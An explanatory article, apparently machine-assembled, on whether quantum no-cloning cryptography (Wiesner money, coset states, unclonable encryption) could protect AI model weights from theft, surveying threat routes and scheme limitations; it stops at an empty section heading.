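# Can no-cloning cryptography prevent the theft or copying of AI model weights?

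## How model weights are copied, and what the no-cloning theorem forbids

No-cloning cryptography is a branch of quantum cryptography that builds ciphertexts, keys, tokens and programs from quantum states. It relies on the fact that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The field began around 1970, when the physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes that a forger could not duplicate even with perfect equipment. Cryptographers have since applied the idea to encrypted messages, digital signatures and software. Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that define what an AI model computes. Developers spend heavily to produce them, and many don't want anyone else to have a copy, so unclonable storage seems like an obvious solution.

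The no-cloning theorem applies only to quantum states, and developers store model weights as ordinary bits. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* that anyone who can read classical information can copy it as often as they like. A scheme that used no-cloning to protect weights would therefore have to make some part of the system quantum, whether the encrypted file, the key to that file, a permit to run the model or the running program itself. Its usefulness would depend on which kinds of theft the quantum part hinders and on when the weights become ordinary bits again.

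### Where the weights are

A neural network's weights are the stored numbers it multiplies its inputs by at each layer, before adding up the results and passing them on. A trillion weights take up one terabyte at 8 bits each, or two terabytes at 16 bits each. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 threat analysis by the US research organisation RAND, also puts frontier models in the terabytes. A terabyte fits on one ordinary solid-state drive. Transferring it takes about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second, or a little over nine days at ten megabits per second, which is slow enough to hide in busy traffic. RAND considers the models' size an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice.

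During training, the weights sit in the memory of many specialised processors and change at every step. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in processor memory, notes that developers have close control at this stage because the values are short-lived and confined to a few tightly managed clusters. The training software periodically saves a complete snapshot of the weights to storage, and one of these snapshots becomes the finished model. To serve users, a machine copies that file from storage over the data-centre network into its main memory, then over internal connections into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), where it stays while the model answers queries. A busy model runs on many such machines, so many complete, legitimate copies exist. Some developers also place copies with cloud companies or license them to customers who run them on their own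 hardware.

Unless the operator takes special measures, all of these copies are readable. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists who can read weights while a model is running: the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several tenants), the host operating system, another tenant with enough privilege, or a person with physical access to the machine. Defenders do benefit from weights being a discrete digital object that a company can gather in one place and guard, whereas know-how about training is scattered over code, documents and people's heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

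### Five routes to a copy

RAND identified 38 ways to access model weights, in nine categories ranging from unpatched software to military takeover, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Grouping attacks into fewer categories, based on what the attacker starts with, is more useful for judging quantum schemes.

An outsider attacking over the network starts with no access to the weights. The attacker exploits a software flaw, steals a password or finds a less protected copy of the file, and then has to send a terabyte of data out of the rightful holder's systems. This last step is usually called exfiltration.

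An insider with storage access has permission to read the weights file or can obtain it. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to recruit or place such an insider, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts insiders as one of two main threats from models that companies use internally, and lists an unauthorised copy of the weights among the principal harms.

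A person with physical access to the machine can bypass much of the software. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. More expensive attacks use probes on the wires between chips. Confidential computing, which runs code in a hardware-isolated and encrypted part of a chip, is meant to prevent most of these physical attacks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that experts ranked it fourth in importance among all the measures they considered. Sources disagree about how well it works. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* includes GPU memory among the places where NVIDIA's version keeps weights encrypted, while *CloakLM* maintains that hardware probing can still recover readable weights from that memory.

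A customer or licensee with a deployed copy does not need to break in, because the developer has already given them the file. The worry is that they will pass it on or keep using it after the licence ends. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for distributing models, lists illegal redistribution among the main threats to weights. This situation is the closest to the one cryptographers invented quantum copy protection for, in which a vendor sells a program to someone it does not trust.

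Unlike the other methods, distillation doesn't require access to the weights. The attacker trains a new model on another model's outputs to reproduce its abilities. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) this way. According to a White House memorandum described in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the resulting model is similar to the original but lacks its full capabilities. A scheme that makes stored weights impossible to copy does not hinder distillation unless it also limits how often anyone can query the model.

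The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The true number of thefts is hard to know, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. Leaks are better documented. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaked by the licensee's route, through outside parties to whom the developer had given access.

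A single stolen copy of the weights lets a thief run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens with the weights in hand costs an estimated half a cent or less. A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) described how the research group Palisade removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Because the owner cannot call a copy back, prevention has to work every time, which is why a defence based on physics is appealing.

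### Qubits, two kinds of measurement, and gentle ones

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, for instance the polarisation of a single photon. Physicists write its two basic states as |0⟩ and |1⟩. Its general state is a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are numbers, called amplitudes, whose squared sizes add up to 1. Two superpositions matter most here:

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

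An experimenter can choose the basis in which to measure a qubit. The standard basis distinguishes |0⟩ from |1⟩, and the Hadamard basis distinguishes |+⟩ from |−⟩. The Hadamard basis is named after the Hadamard gate, an operation that turns |0⟩ into |+⟩ and |1⟩ into |−⟩, and back again. Measuring a qubit in state |0⟩ in the standard basis always gives 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Measuring the same qubit in the Hadamard basis gives + or − with equal probability and leaves it in the corresponding state, |+⟩ or |−⟩. The result doesn't reveal that the qubit was originally in state |0⟩. Someone who measures a qubit without knowing the basis it was prepared in therefore risks destroying the information they want.

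The damage depends on how uncertain the outcome was. If an outcome is nearly certain, obtaining it barely disturbs the state, a fact known as gentle measurement. Aaronson shows that if a measurement yields some outcome with probability 1 − ε, then after that outcome one can recover a state within distance √ε of the original. Distance here is the most that the probability of any later test result can differ between the two states. If ε is one in a million, that difference is at most one in a thousand.

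These small errors can add up over repeated runs. At that error rate, a thousand runs could in the worst case ruin the state, but if ε is one in a trillion, a thousand runs shift it by at most a thousandth. So the owner can run a quantum program many times, provided it almost always gives the right answer.

Gentle measurement also helps thieves. If measuring a quantum state yields a particular string of ordinary bits with near certainty, the holder can record the string and still have the state. If that string is the decrypted weight file, the holder can then copy the file at will.

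### The theorem, and what it leaves open

William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published the no-cloning theorem in 1982. The proof uses only one property of quantum mechanics, linearity, which means that applying a process to a sum of states gives the sum of its results for each state.

Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. Given |0⟩ it must produce |0⟩|0⟩, and given |1⟩ it must produce |1⟩|1⟩. By linearity, when somebody feeds it |+⟩ it produces

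(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

Two genuine copies of |+⟩ would be

|+⟩|+⟩ = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2.

A machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly must fail on |+⟩. When it is given |+⟩ and both output qubits are measured in the standard basis, the results always agree, whereas two true copies of |+⟩ would disagree half the time. No machine can therefore copy every quantum state. Extra working space inside the machine does not help, because the two outputs still always agree.

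A machine can copy every state in a set if and only if some measurement can perfectly tell apart any two different states in the set. Quantum processes preserve the overlap between two states, a number whose size is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones. Copying both states would square their overlap. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so no machine can copy two states that partly overlap.

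The no-cloning theorem does not protect an ordinary weight file, because its bits correspond to the states |0⟩ and |1⟩, which have overlap 0 and can therefore be copied. Even if someone loaded all 8 trillion bits of a model into 8 trillion qubits, one bit per qubit, a thief could copy them as easily as from a disk.

The theorem also doesn't stop anyone from copying a *known* quantum state, since anyone with the recipe for the state can prepare as many copies as they like. The recipe is a string of ordinary bits, so the issuer of an unclonable object must either keep the recipe secret or destroy it after use.

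The theorem also allows a quantum state to be moved. A thief could carry off a quantum memory or send its contents down an optical fibre, and the theorem guarantees only that the rightful holder would no longer have them. (Whether the thief could instead convert the state to ordinary bits and rebuild it elsewhere, which cryptographers call telegraphing, is a separate problem.) This is tolerable for money, because stealing a banknote doesn't change the total in circulation, but a stolen model that works for the thief is a serious loss even if the owner's copy is gone.

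Finally, the theorem rules out only perfect copies. In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery described a machine that turns any qubit into two imperfect copies, each with a fidelity of 5/6, so each would pass a test for the original state five times in six. A cryptographer therefore needs a bound on how well the best possible attack can do, and that bound depends on the states used.

### Wiesner's banknote

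Wiesner's quantum money scheme gives the clearest such bound. The bank prepares a note from n qubits, sets each at random to |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ or |−⟩, prints a serial number on the note, and keeps a secret record of its choices. When a customer returns the note, the bank looks up the serial number and measures each qubit in the basis used to prepare it. A genuine note gives the expected results every time, and the measurements leave its qubits unchanged.

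A forger does not know the bases. The obvious attack on one qubit is to measure it in the standard basis and prepare two new qubits in the resulting state. Half the time this is the right basis, and both new qubits pass. Otherwise each passes with probability 1/2, so both pass with probability 1/4. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Attacks that keep the qubit in superposition can do better. *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money* (Molina, Vidick and Watrous, 2012) shows that the best attack turns one n-qubit note into two that both pass with probability exactly (3/4)ⁿ. Operating on all the qubits jointly is no better than attacking them one at a time. The chance is about 3 in 10 trillion for 100 qubits and about 1 in 10²⁵ for 200.

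The number n here is a security parameter, which sets the size of a cryptographic scheme. As n increases, the honest parties' work should grow no faster than some fixed power of n, while the attacker's chance of success should fall faster than one over any power of n. Cryptographers call such a chance negligible. In Wiesner's scheme, the bank's work grows in proportion to n, and each doubling of n squares the forger's already small chance of success.

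A forger's chance of success depends on how the bank checks the note. In a variant that Molina and colleagues analysed, the customer keeps the note, the bank names a random basis for each qubit, and the customer measures the qubits and reports the results over an ordinary telephone or data line. A forger's best chance of passing two such checks is (3/4 + √2/8)ⁿ, or roughly 0.927ⁿ, for a note of n qubits. That is about 1 in 2,000 with 100 qubits, and it takes about 380 qubits to match the security that the original check provides with 100.

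The bound also covers only a forger who takes one note and submits two. Molina and colleagues note this limit and describe an attack that requires no initial note. The forger prepares n entangled pairs of qubits, whose measurement results are linked, and sends the bank one qubit from each pair. With probability 2⁻ⁿ the bank accepts them, and the qubits the forger kept become a second valid note. More seriously, Nagaj, Sattath and colleagues (2014), in *An adaptive attack on Wiesner's quantum money*, broke the scheme for banks that return valid notes after checking them. The attacker tampers very slightly with a single qubit and submits the note. The check is nearly certain to pass, so by gentle measurement the note comes back almost intact, and the attacker's apparatus keeps a little information about the qubit. The attacker repeats this until the qubit's state is known, then moves to the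 next qubit. They conclude that the bank must replace every note it validates with a fresh one.

That attack worked because the bank revealed too much when it answered queries about the note, not because the note's physics was flawed. A data centre that protected weights by automatically checking quantum credentials thousands of times a day would give attackers the same opportunity.

### States that anyone can check

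Only the bank can verify Wiesner's money, because verification requires the secret record. A program that runs on a customer's machine needs a quantum state that works there without the bank. One approach is a state that anyone can recognise but nobody can duplicate. Aaronson observes that an attacker with unlimited computing power could try all possible states until one passed the public test. Security must therefore rest on the assumption that some computation is too hard, as it does for most cryptography in daily use. Aaronson adds that this still improves on classical information alone, which makes the task impossible under any assumption.

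Aaronson and Christiano (2012), in *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces*, found the construction that most later schemes build on. It works with strings of n bits. Two strings add bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and a subspace is a set of strings that contains the sum of any two of its members. Take n = 4 and

A = {0000, 1100, 0110, 1010}.

Adding 1100 to 0110 gives 1010, which is in the set, and the other sums work out too. Every subspace has a dual, written A⊥: the strings that share an even number of 1s with every member of A. For this A,

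A⊥ = {0000, 1110, 0001, 1111}.

The string 1110, for example, has two 1s in common with 1100, two with 0110 and two with 1010. The subspace state of A is the equal superposition of its members,

|A⟩ = ½(|0000⟩ + |1100⟩ + |0110⟩ + |1010⟩).

Measured in the standard basis, it gives one of the four strings of A at random. Apply a Hadamard gate to every qubit first, and the state becomes

½(|0000⟩ + |1110⟩ + |0001⟩ + |1111⟩),

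so the same measurement now gives a random string of the dual. The reason is interference. After the Hadamard gates, each member of A contributes to the amplitude of every four-bit string, with a plus sign if the two have an even number of 1s in common and a minus sign otherwise. For 1110 all four contributions are positive and add up. For 1000 two are positive and two negative, and they cancel. Only strings of the dual survive.

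The holder of one copy can thus obtain a string of A or a string of A⊥, and must choose between them. Suppose the standard measurement gives 1100. The qubits are now in the state |1100⟩, which holds no information about the other three members of A, and a Hadamard measurement returns any of the 16 four-bit strings with equal probability. The chance of getting a non-zero string of A⊥ is 3 in 16. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) and similar work exclude 0000 from the game because it belongs to every subspace. An attacker can realistically succeed by luck with four bits, but with n bits and a random A of half the full dimension, the chance is about 2 to the power −n/2, which is 3 in 10³⁹ for n = 256. Cryptographers call the impossibility of getting both strings direct-product hardness. Shalev Ben-David and Or Sattath proved it for attackers who have the state and a limited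 number of uses of devices that recognise members of A and of A⊥.

Such recognising devices also make the state publicly checkable. The verifier tests whether the qubits hold a member of A without finding out which member, since finding out would destroy the state. The verifier then applies the Hadamard gates and tests for membership in A⊥. The state |A⟩ passes both tests with certainty, so they leave it intact, and no other state is certain to pass both.

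### Coset states

Coladangelo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, added two secret shifts to this picture, s and s′, each a string of n bits. Adding s to every member of A gives a shifted set, or coset, written A + s. The coset state is

|A(s, s′)⟩ = (1/√|A|) Σ ± |a + s⟩,

where the sum runs over the members a of A, |A| is their number, and the sign is minus whenever a has an odd number of 1s in common with s′. Take the same A as before, with s = 0001 and s′ = 1000. The state is

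½(|0001⟩ − |1101⟩ + |0111⟩ − |1011⟩).

Measuring the state in the standard basis returns a string of A + s. Measuring it after applying Hadamard gates returns a string of A⊥ + s′, here one of 1000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The shift s moves the strings that appear in the standard basis, and the signs encode s′. The Hadamard gates swap these two roles. *Towards Unclonable Cryptography in the Plain Model* (2023) states this as an identity.

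These states are hard to copy only if A stays secret. Different shifts give four distinct cosets of A and four of A⊥, hence 16 coset states for this one subspace. *On the Feasibility of Unclonable Encryption, and More* (2022) recalls that for any fixed A the coset states are perfectly distinguishable, so by the overlap argument they are also perfectly copyable. Someone who knows A can learn both shifts with one measurement, without disturbing the state, and then make any number of copies. A thief does not know which of the possible subspaces the maker chose. There are only 35 of the right size for four bits, but an astronomical number for a few hundred bits.

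Cryptographers test this with a game that models a theft by several people. A thief receives a random coset state and divides it in any way between two accomplices, who cannot communicate afterwards. The referee then tells both accomplices what A is. They win if one names a string in A + s and the other names a string in A⊥ + s′. A thief who knew A beforehand could read both shifts and pass them on, but this thief must divide the state without knowing A. Measuring in one basis gives both accomplices information about the same shift and destroys the information about the other, and no other way of dividing the state does much better. Coladangelo and colleagues conjectured that the chance of winning is negligible, and Eric Culf and Thomas Vidick proved it soon afterwards, with no assumption about computing power. The property is a form of monogamy of entanglement, the rule that a quantum system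 strongly linked to one partner cannot be as strongly linked to another. Work on it continues in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026), which again builds its ciphertexts from coset states.

### From ideal black boxes to real code

All public checking depends on programs that recognise members of a secret set without revealing the set. In the four-bit example, a simple checker for A needs only two lines: accept a string if it shares an even number of 1s with 1110 and also with 0001. But anyone who read that code could use the two strings to work out A and forge money. The checker has to run on the user's machine while hiding its contents. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it runs as before but its code reveals as little as possible.

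Many proofs avoid this difficulty by working in an oracle model, where everyone, including attackers, can query an ideal checker that has no code to inspect. The proofs then count how many queries an attack would need. Aaronson proved a strengthened no-cloning theorem in this setting, showing that duplicating a general n-qubit state takes a number of queries that grows roughly as the square root of 2ⁿ, even with an oracle that recognises the state. That oracle was a quantum operation. Aaronson's lecture notes *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) explain that the hidden subspaces of 2012 improved on this because they need only a classical oracle, an ordinary yes-or-no function that real code can compute and that the user may query in superposition.

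An oracle proof rules out attacks that treat the published programs as sealed boxes, but not attacks that examine their code. Aaronson and Christiano also proposed a concrete version of their quantum money, in which the published checker for each subspace was a set of random polynomials that equal zero only on the strings in that subspace. *Cryptanalysis of Three Quantum Money Schemes* (2022) breaks this version, without contradicting the oracle proof, by giving an efficient quantum algorithm for the problem its security relied on. The algorithm also breaks a noisier variant from the same proposal, because earlier work had shown that the problems underlying the two versions are equivalent.

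Proofs in the plain model deal with actual code, under stated assumptions about which computations are hard. Most plain-model results on unclonable states assume that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a method of obfuscating programs so that, given two programs of the same length that produce the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a given obfuscated program came from. Cryptographers use this guarantee indirectly to hide a subspace. Mark Zhandry's proof for subspace money replaces the checker for A with a checker for a larger random subspace that contains A. The two checkers disagree only on strings that an efficient attacker cannot find, so, with some further standard cryptography, the attacker cannot notice the replacement. The published code then no longer determines A, so the attacker must again copy a state that the code does not identify.

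Coladangelo and colleagues moved from plain subspaces to cosets because the same approach ran into a technical barrier when used to prove direct-product hardness for subspaces. They proved that an efficient quantum attacker who holds one coset state, together with obfuscated checkers for both of its cosets, has only a negligible chance of producing a string from each coset. The proof assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and an indistinguishability obfuscator that resists quantum computers. The obfuscator then known from widely believed assumptions does not resist quantum computers. Other proposals might, and Coladangelo and colleagues judged that these candidates made it plausible that a quantum-resistant obfuscator exists.

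## Encrypting stored weights so that the ciphertext cannot be copied

If a company encrypts its weights with an ordinary cipher, a thief can copy the encrypted file without leaving a trace and wait until the key leaks, an insider sells it or someone breaks the cipher. Unclonable encryption makes the stored ciphertext a quantum state, so a thief cannot make a duplicate to decrypt later.

Daniel Gottesman took a first step toward ciphertext that cannot be copied in 2003, with what is now called tamper-evident encryption. It lets the recipient detect an eavesdropper who has learned anything useful from the ciphertext (Lord, 2025, *Cryptographic Applications of the Quantum No-Cloning Principle for Messages, Programs, and Advice*). Gottesman left open whether an attacker who didn't mind being detected could split one ciphertext into two pieces, each enough to recover the message once the key was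 revealed. *Uncloneable Quantum Encryption via Oracles* (Broadbent and Lord, 2019) turned that problem into a formal definition.

### The splitting game

The definition uses a game with the same set-up as the one for coset states, except that the attacker now divides a quantum ciphertext. Alice produces it by encrypting a message under a random key, which she reveals to the two separated accomplices, Bob and Charlie, only after the split. They win only if both identify the message.

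Bob can always succeed, because the attacker can pass him the whole ciphertext and he can decrypt it like any honest recipient. The game must also ban communication, since otherwise Bob could tell Charlie the message. So the game limits how many people can decrypt independently, but it does not keep the message from someone who has both the ciphertext and the key.

The game has two versions. In the version for search security, Alice picks n random bits and both accomplices must recover all of them. Broadbent and Lord's first scheme stores each bit in one of Wiesner's four banknote states, and the accomplices win with probability at most (½ + 1/(2√2))ⁿ, or about 0.854ⁿ. For 256 bits that is roughly 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷. But search security still allows Bob and Charlie to each recover most of the message, and most of a weight file might be enough for a thief.

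Indistinguishability security is stricter. The attacker chooses two messages, Alice encrypts one of them at random, and both accomplices must say which. They can always win half the time, either by agreeing on a guess in advance or by letting Bob decrypt while Charlie guesses. A scheme is secure if no attack does more than negligibly better than one half. (For one-bit messages the two versions are the same, as *The uncloneable bit exists* (2026) notes.)

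Cryptographers took years to achieve this, and the first constructions worked only in oracle models. In *Uncloneable encryption from decoupling*, published in *Nature Physics* in February 2026, Archishna Bhattacharyya and Eric Culf built a scheme without oracles or assumptions about computing power. However, the attackers' chance of success exceeded one half by an amount that shrank only as one over a power of the ciphertext's size. With Anne Broadbent, they made that amount exponentially small in *The uncloneable bit exists*, but encryption and decryption then took exponential time.

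In July 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai found a scheme with neither drawback, and Ragavan (2026) independently found one in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*. The three then merged their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026).

### Hiding a bit in a Pauli string

The scheme uses the three Pauli measurements of a qubit, X, Y and Z. Z measures in the standard basis, X in the Hadamard basis, and Y in the basis made up of (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2, where i is the square root of −1. Z gives +1 for |0⟩ and −1 for |1⟩, X gives +1 for |+⟩ and −1 for |−⟩, and Y gives +1 for the first of its two states and −1 for the second. A fourth letter, I, means that the qubit is not measured and counts as +1.

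A Pauli string assigns one letter to each of n qubits, and its value is the product of the n results. The secret key is a random Pauli string other than the all-I string. There are 4ⁿ − 1 possible keys, each stored in 2n bits.

Alice chooses random measurement results whose product is +1 to encrypt a 0, or −1 to encrypt a 1, and prepares each qubit in the state that gives its result. A qubit marked I gets |0⟩ or |1⟩ at random. The recipient decrypts by measuring each qubit in the basis named by its letter and multiplying the results. With two qubits and the key XZ, for example, a 0 becomes |+⟩|0⟩ or |−⟩|1⟩, and a 1 becomes |+⟩|1⟩ or |−⟩|0⟩. Alice and the recipient never have to operate on more than one qubit at a time.

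Ananth and colleagues prove that Bob and Charlie both recover the bit with probability at most

½ + ½√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1)).

For n = 2 this is about 0.76, which gives little protection. For n = 128 the advantage over one half is about 2⁻⁶⁵, or 1 in 37 billion billion, however powerful the attackers' computers are. An earlier result by Broadbent, Culf and Denis Rochette implies that no scheme with n-qubit ciphertexts and error-free decryption can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

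The proof starts by calculating the chance that Bob and Charlie are both right. Let p_B and p_C be their individual chances of being right, and p_D the chance that they disagree. Since the message is one bit, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the chance that both are right is (p_B + p_C − p_D)/2. For this to exceed one half, each must be right often and they must seldom disagree.

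The structure of the Pauli strings limits how well both can do. Any two strings either commute, in which case one experimenter can measure both values at once, or anticommute, in which case measuring one value randomises the other. Every key anticommutes with exactly half of all Pauli strings. Bob's ability to predict the values of many strings therefore gets in the way of Charlie's. The proof represents each accomplice's success, averaged over all keys, by a matrix, and shows that the product of the two matrices has size at most 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1). If Bob's and Charlie's successes were independent, it would follow that

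(2p_B − 1)(2p_C − 1) ≤ 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1),

and the proof would be almost finished.

However, an attacker can correlate them. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether Bob or Charlie gets the whole ciphertext, and leaves the other to guess. Each is then right with probability 3/4, which violates the inequality. But they disagree half the time, so their chance of winning is (¾ + ¾ − ½)/2 = ½, no better than guessing. The proof handles such cases by inserting a filter between the two matrices that gives less weight to cases where the accomplices disagree. Writing the filter as an infinite series and bounding each term shows that the filtered product is also at most 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1). Applying this to the best possible attack, with winning probability ½ + t/2, gives t² ≤ 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1).

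A simpler scheme would use only X and Z. Its ciphertexts would be Wiesner's banknote states, which cryptographers usually call BB84 states after a 1984 protocol for agreeing on secret keys. This scheme fails, and adding qubits does not help. Two strings of X's and Z's commute whenever they differ in an even number of places. For example, XX commutes with ZZ, and XZ with ZX. The 2ⁿ keys therefore fall into two equal families of commuting strings, and an attacker can measure the values of a whole family at once. The results are ordinary bits, so both accomplices can have the full list. If the key belongs to that family, they both decrypt perfectly. Otherwise they make the same guess, which is right half the time, so they win with probability ¾ overall for every n. *The curious case of "XOR repetition" of monogamy-of-entanglement games* (2025), by Andrea Coladangelo, Qipeng Liu and Ziyi Xie,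 gives a better attack that wins with probability cos²(π/8), or about 0.854, also for every n.

Measuring a commuting family gains an attacker almost nothing against the full set of Pauli strings, because the largest such family contains only a fraction 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of the keys. The proof gives a bound of ½ + ½√(2ⁿ/K) for any set of K keys. The scheme with only X and Z has exactly 2ⁿ keys, so its bound is 1, which rules out no attack. Ananth and colleagues report that Coladangelo, Liu and Xie have since made BB84 states work by hiding the message in the parity of a random subset of the qubits instead of all of them.

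OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the scheme and its proof, in separate conversations with Ragavan and with Ananth and Sahai. The three also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version covers correct decryption and the security bound, but not the efficiency of encryption and decryption, which is easy to see from the construction.

### From one bit to a weight file

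Encrypting a long message one bit at a time loses the guarantee, as Hiroka, Kitagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Combiners and Universal Constructions for Quantum Cryptography*. Suppose the attacker's two candidate messages are all 0s and all 1s. The attacker gives Bob the qubits for the first bit and Charlie those for the second, and both can tell which message Alice sent. With a weight file, Bob could take half of the model's layers and Charlie the other half.

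*Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages* (Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf, 2026) avoids this by encrypting the message as a whole, still without computational assumptions. Alice adds random bits to an m-bit message until it is n bits long, loads it into n qubits and applies a random Clifford circuit. Clifford circuits consist of Hadamard gates and two other basic gates, one of which acts on pairs of qubits. The choice of circuit is the key, and the recipient runs the circuit backwards to read the message. The attackers' advantage is at most 1/(2√(2ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁺¹)), so 127 extra qubits limit it to 2⁻⁶⁵ for a message of any length. However, Alice and the recipient need quantum computers that can entangle all the qubits, whereas the Pauli scheme needs only single-qubit preparation and measurement.

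The table compares the resources needed to encrypt a terabyte of weights with those needed to encrypt a single 256-bit key. The figures follow from the two constructions, with the advantage set at 2⁻⁶⁵ (for each separate bit in the Pauli rows). Specifying a random Clifford circuit on n qubits takes about 2n² bits.

| Message | Scheme | Qubits | Secret classical key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte | Pauli, bit by bit | 10¹⁵ | 256 terabytes |
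| One terabyte | Clifford, as a whole | 8 × 10¹² | 16 trillion terabytes |
| 256 bits | Pauli, bit by bit | 33,000 | 8 kilobytes |
| 256 bits | Clifford, as a whole | 383 | 37 kilobytes |

The key lengths in the last column are enough to rule out encrypting the weights directly. A better construction might shorten the key, but Bartusek and Goldin (2026) note in *A Note on Boosting Uncloneable Encryption in Microcrypt* that encrypting more bits than the key contains always requires computational assumptions. Unconditional security for a terabyte of weights therefore requires at least a terabyte of secret key, and an owner who could store that key safely could store the weights there instead.

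A hybrid design is more practical. The owner encrypts the weights with an ordinary cipher under a 256-bit key k, keeps the encrypted file on ordinary disks, and stores k in an unclonable quantum ciphertext. Anyone can copy the file, but a thief who splits the quantum ciphertext cannot enable two separated people to both recover k.

Several published schemes resemble this one. Broadbent and Lord's second scheme stores a random string in Wiesner's states and masks the message with the output of a keyed function applied to that string. They prove that the probability of both accomplices recovering a random n-bit message is at most 9/2ⁿ plus a negligible amount. Their proof treats the function as an ideal black box, and their indistinguishability result covers only messages of fixed length and accomplices who share no entanglement. *Quantum cryptography with classical communication* (2022) describes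 "hybrid encryption", which combines Wiesner's states with a classical one-time pad, and proves search security for it.

Bartusek and Goldin come closest to what the hybrid needs. They combine any unclonable scheme for one bit with ordinary reusable encryption to get indistinguishability security for long messages without an oracle. The sender wraps the message in a garbled circuit, a scrambled program that reveals only its output. In the proof, they replace this program with one that decrypts an unclonable bit and outputs one of two messages depending on that bit. The accomplices cannot notice the replacement, so if both could read the message, both could also learn the unclonable bit.

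None of these proofs covers the simplest hybrid, in which a standard cipher such as AES encrypts the weights under k. The usual argument for layered encryption replaces k inside the inner ciphertext with an unrelated string and shows that nobody can detect the change. Here Bob might detect it, because unclonable encryption lets one accomplice decrypt. The security of the simple hybrid is therefore a plausible inference from Broadbent and Lord's proof, which covers a very similar design with an idealised cipher.

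### After the first decryption

To run the model, a data centre has to recover k, decrypt the weights and load them into GPU memory. The weights are then ordinary bits, and anyone who can read the memory can copy them. No improvement to the scheme could prevent this, because decryption has to return the classical message. In the hybrid, k also becomes an ordinary string of 32 bytes. Anyone who sees it once can decrypt every copy of the encrypted file, and 32 bytes are far easier to smuggle out than a terabyte.

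In the Pauli scheme, the measurements used for decryption leave the qubits unchanged, just as the bank's measurements do when it checks one of Wiesner's notes. An insider with access to both the ciphertext and its key can therefore read the message and return the ciphertext intact.

Unclonable encryption therefore hinders only a thief who reaches the stored ciphertext before getting the key, such as an outsider who breaks into a storage server or an employee who can enter the vault but not decrypt. It does not stop an insider cleared to decrypt, a probe on a running machine, a licensee with a working copy, or distillation. It could therefore be useful only for weights that nobody is running.

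Transport is the most convincing of these. Broadbent and Lord consider an eavesdropper who has no quantum memory and so must measure the ciphertext as it passes. The results are ordinary bits, which the eavesdropper could copy and give to two accomplices. If those bits were enough to read the message once the key leaked, both accomplices could read it and would win the game. So the eavesdropper gains nothing useful, even if the key leaks years later. In the hybrid, this protects k but not the encrypted weight file, which the eavesdropper can record and keep in case someone breaks the cipher.

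A developer could also place the quantum ciphertext in escrow, for release to a regulator or customer under agreed conditions, and give the decryption key to someone else. A dishonest escrow agent could pass the ciphertext on but could not secretly keep a working copy. With the 383-qubit version, the chance that both the returned ciphertext and a piece kept by somebody else can be decrypted is below 1 in 10¹⁹.

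Unclonability is partly a drawback for a cold backup, a copy kept offline in case the others are lost. The owner cannot duplicate the ciphertext either, so they would have to make several at the outset, each of which could be stolen. The qubits would also have to survive for as long as the backup might be needed.

Owners can already get similar protection with classical tools by keeping the encrypted weights in one place and k in another. They can also split k into two random-looking strings that reveal it only in combination, and store these in separate vaults. The quantum version still depends on a classical secret, which is 8 or 37 kilobytes long instead of 32 bytes. If the owner has a safe place for that secret, k would be safe there too. The quantum version does prevent a thief who reaches the ciphertext first from copying it and quietly waiting to get the secret. This is useful if the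 two thefts happen months or years apart, but a thief who takes the quantum ciphertext itself and later obtains the secret still gets the weights.

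## Copy-protecting a program that must keep running

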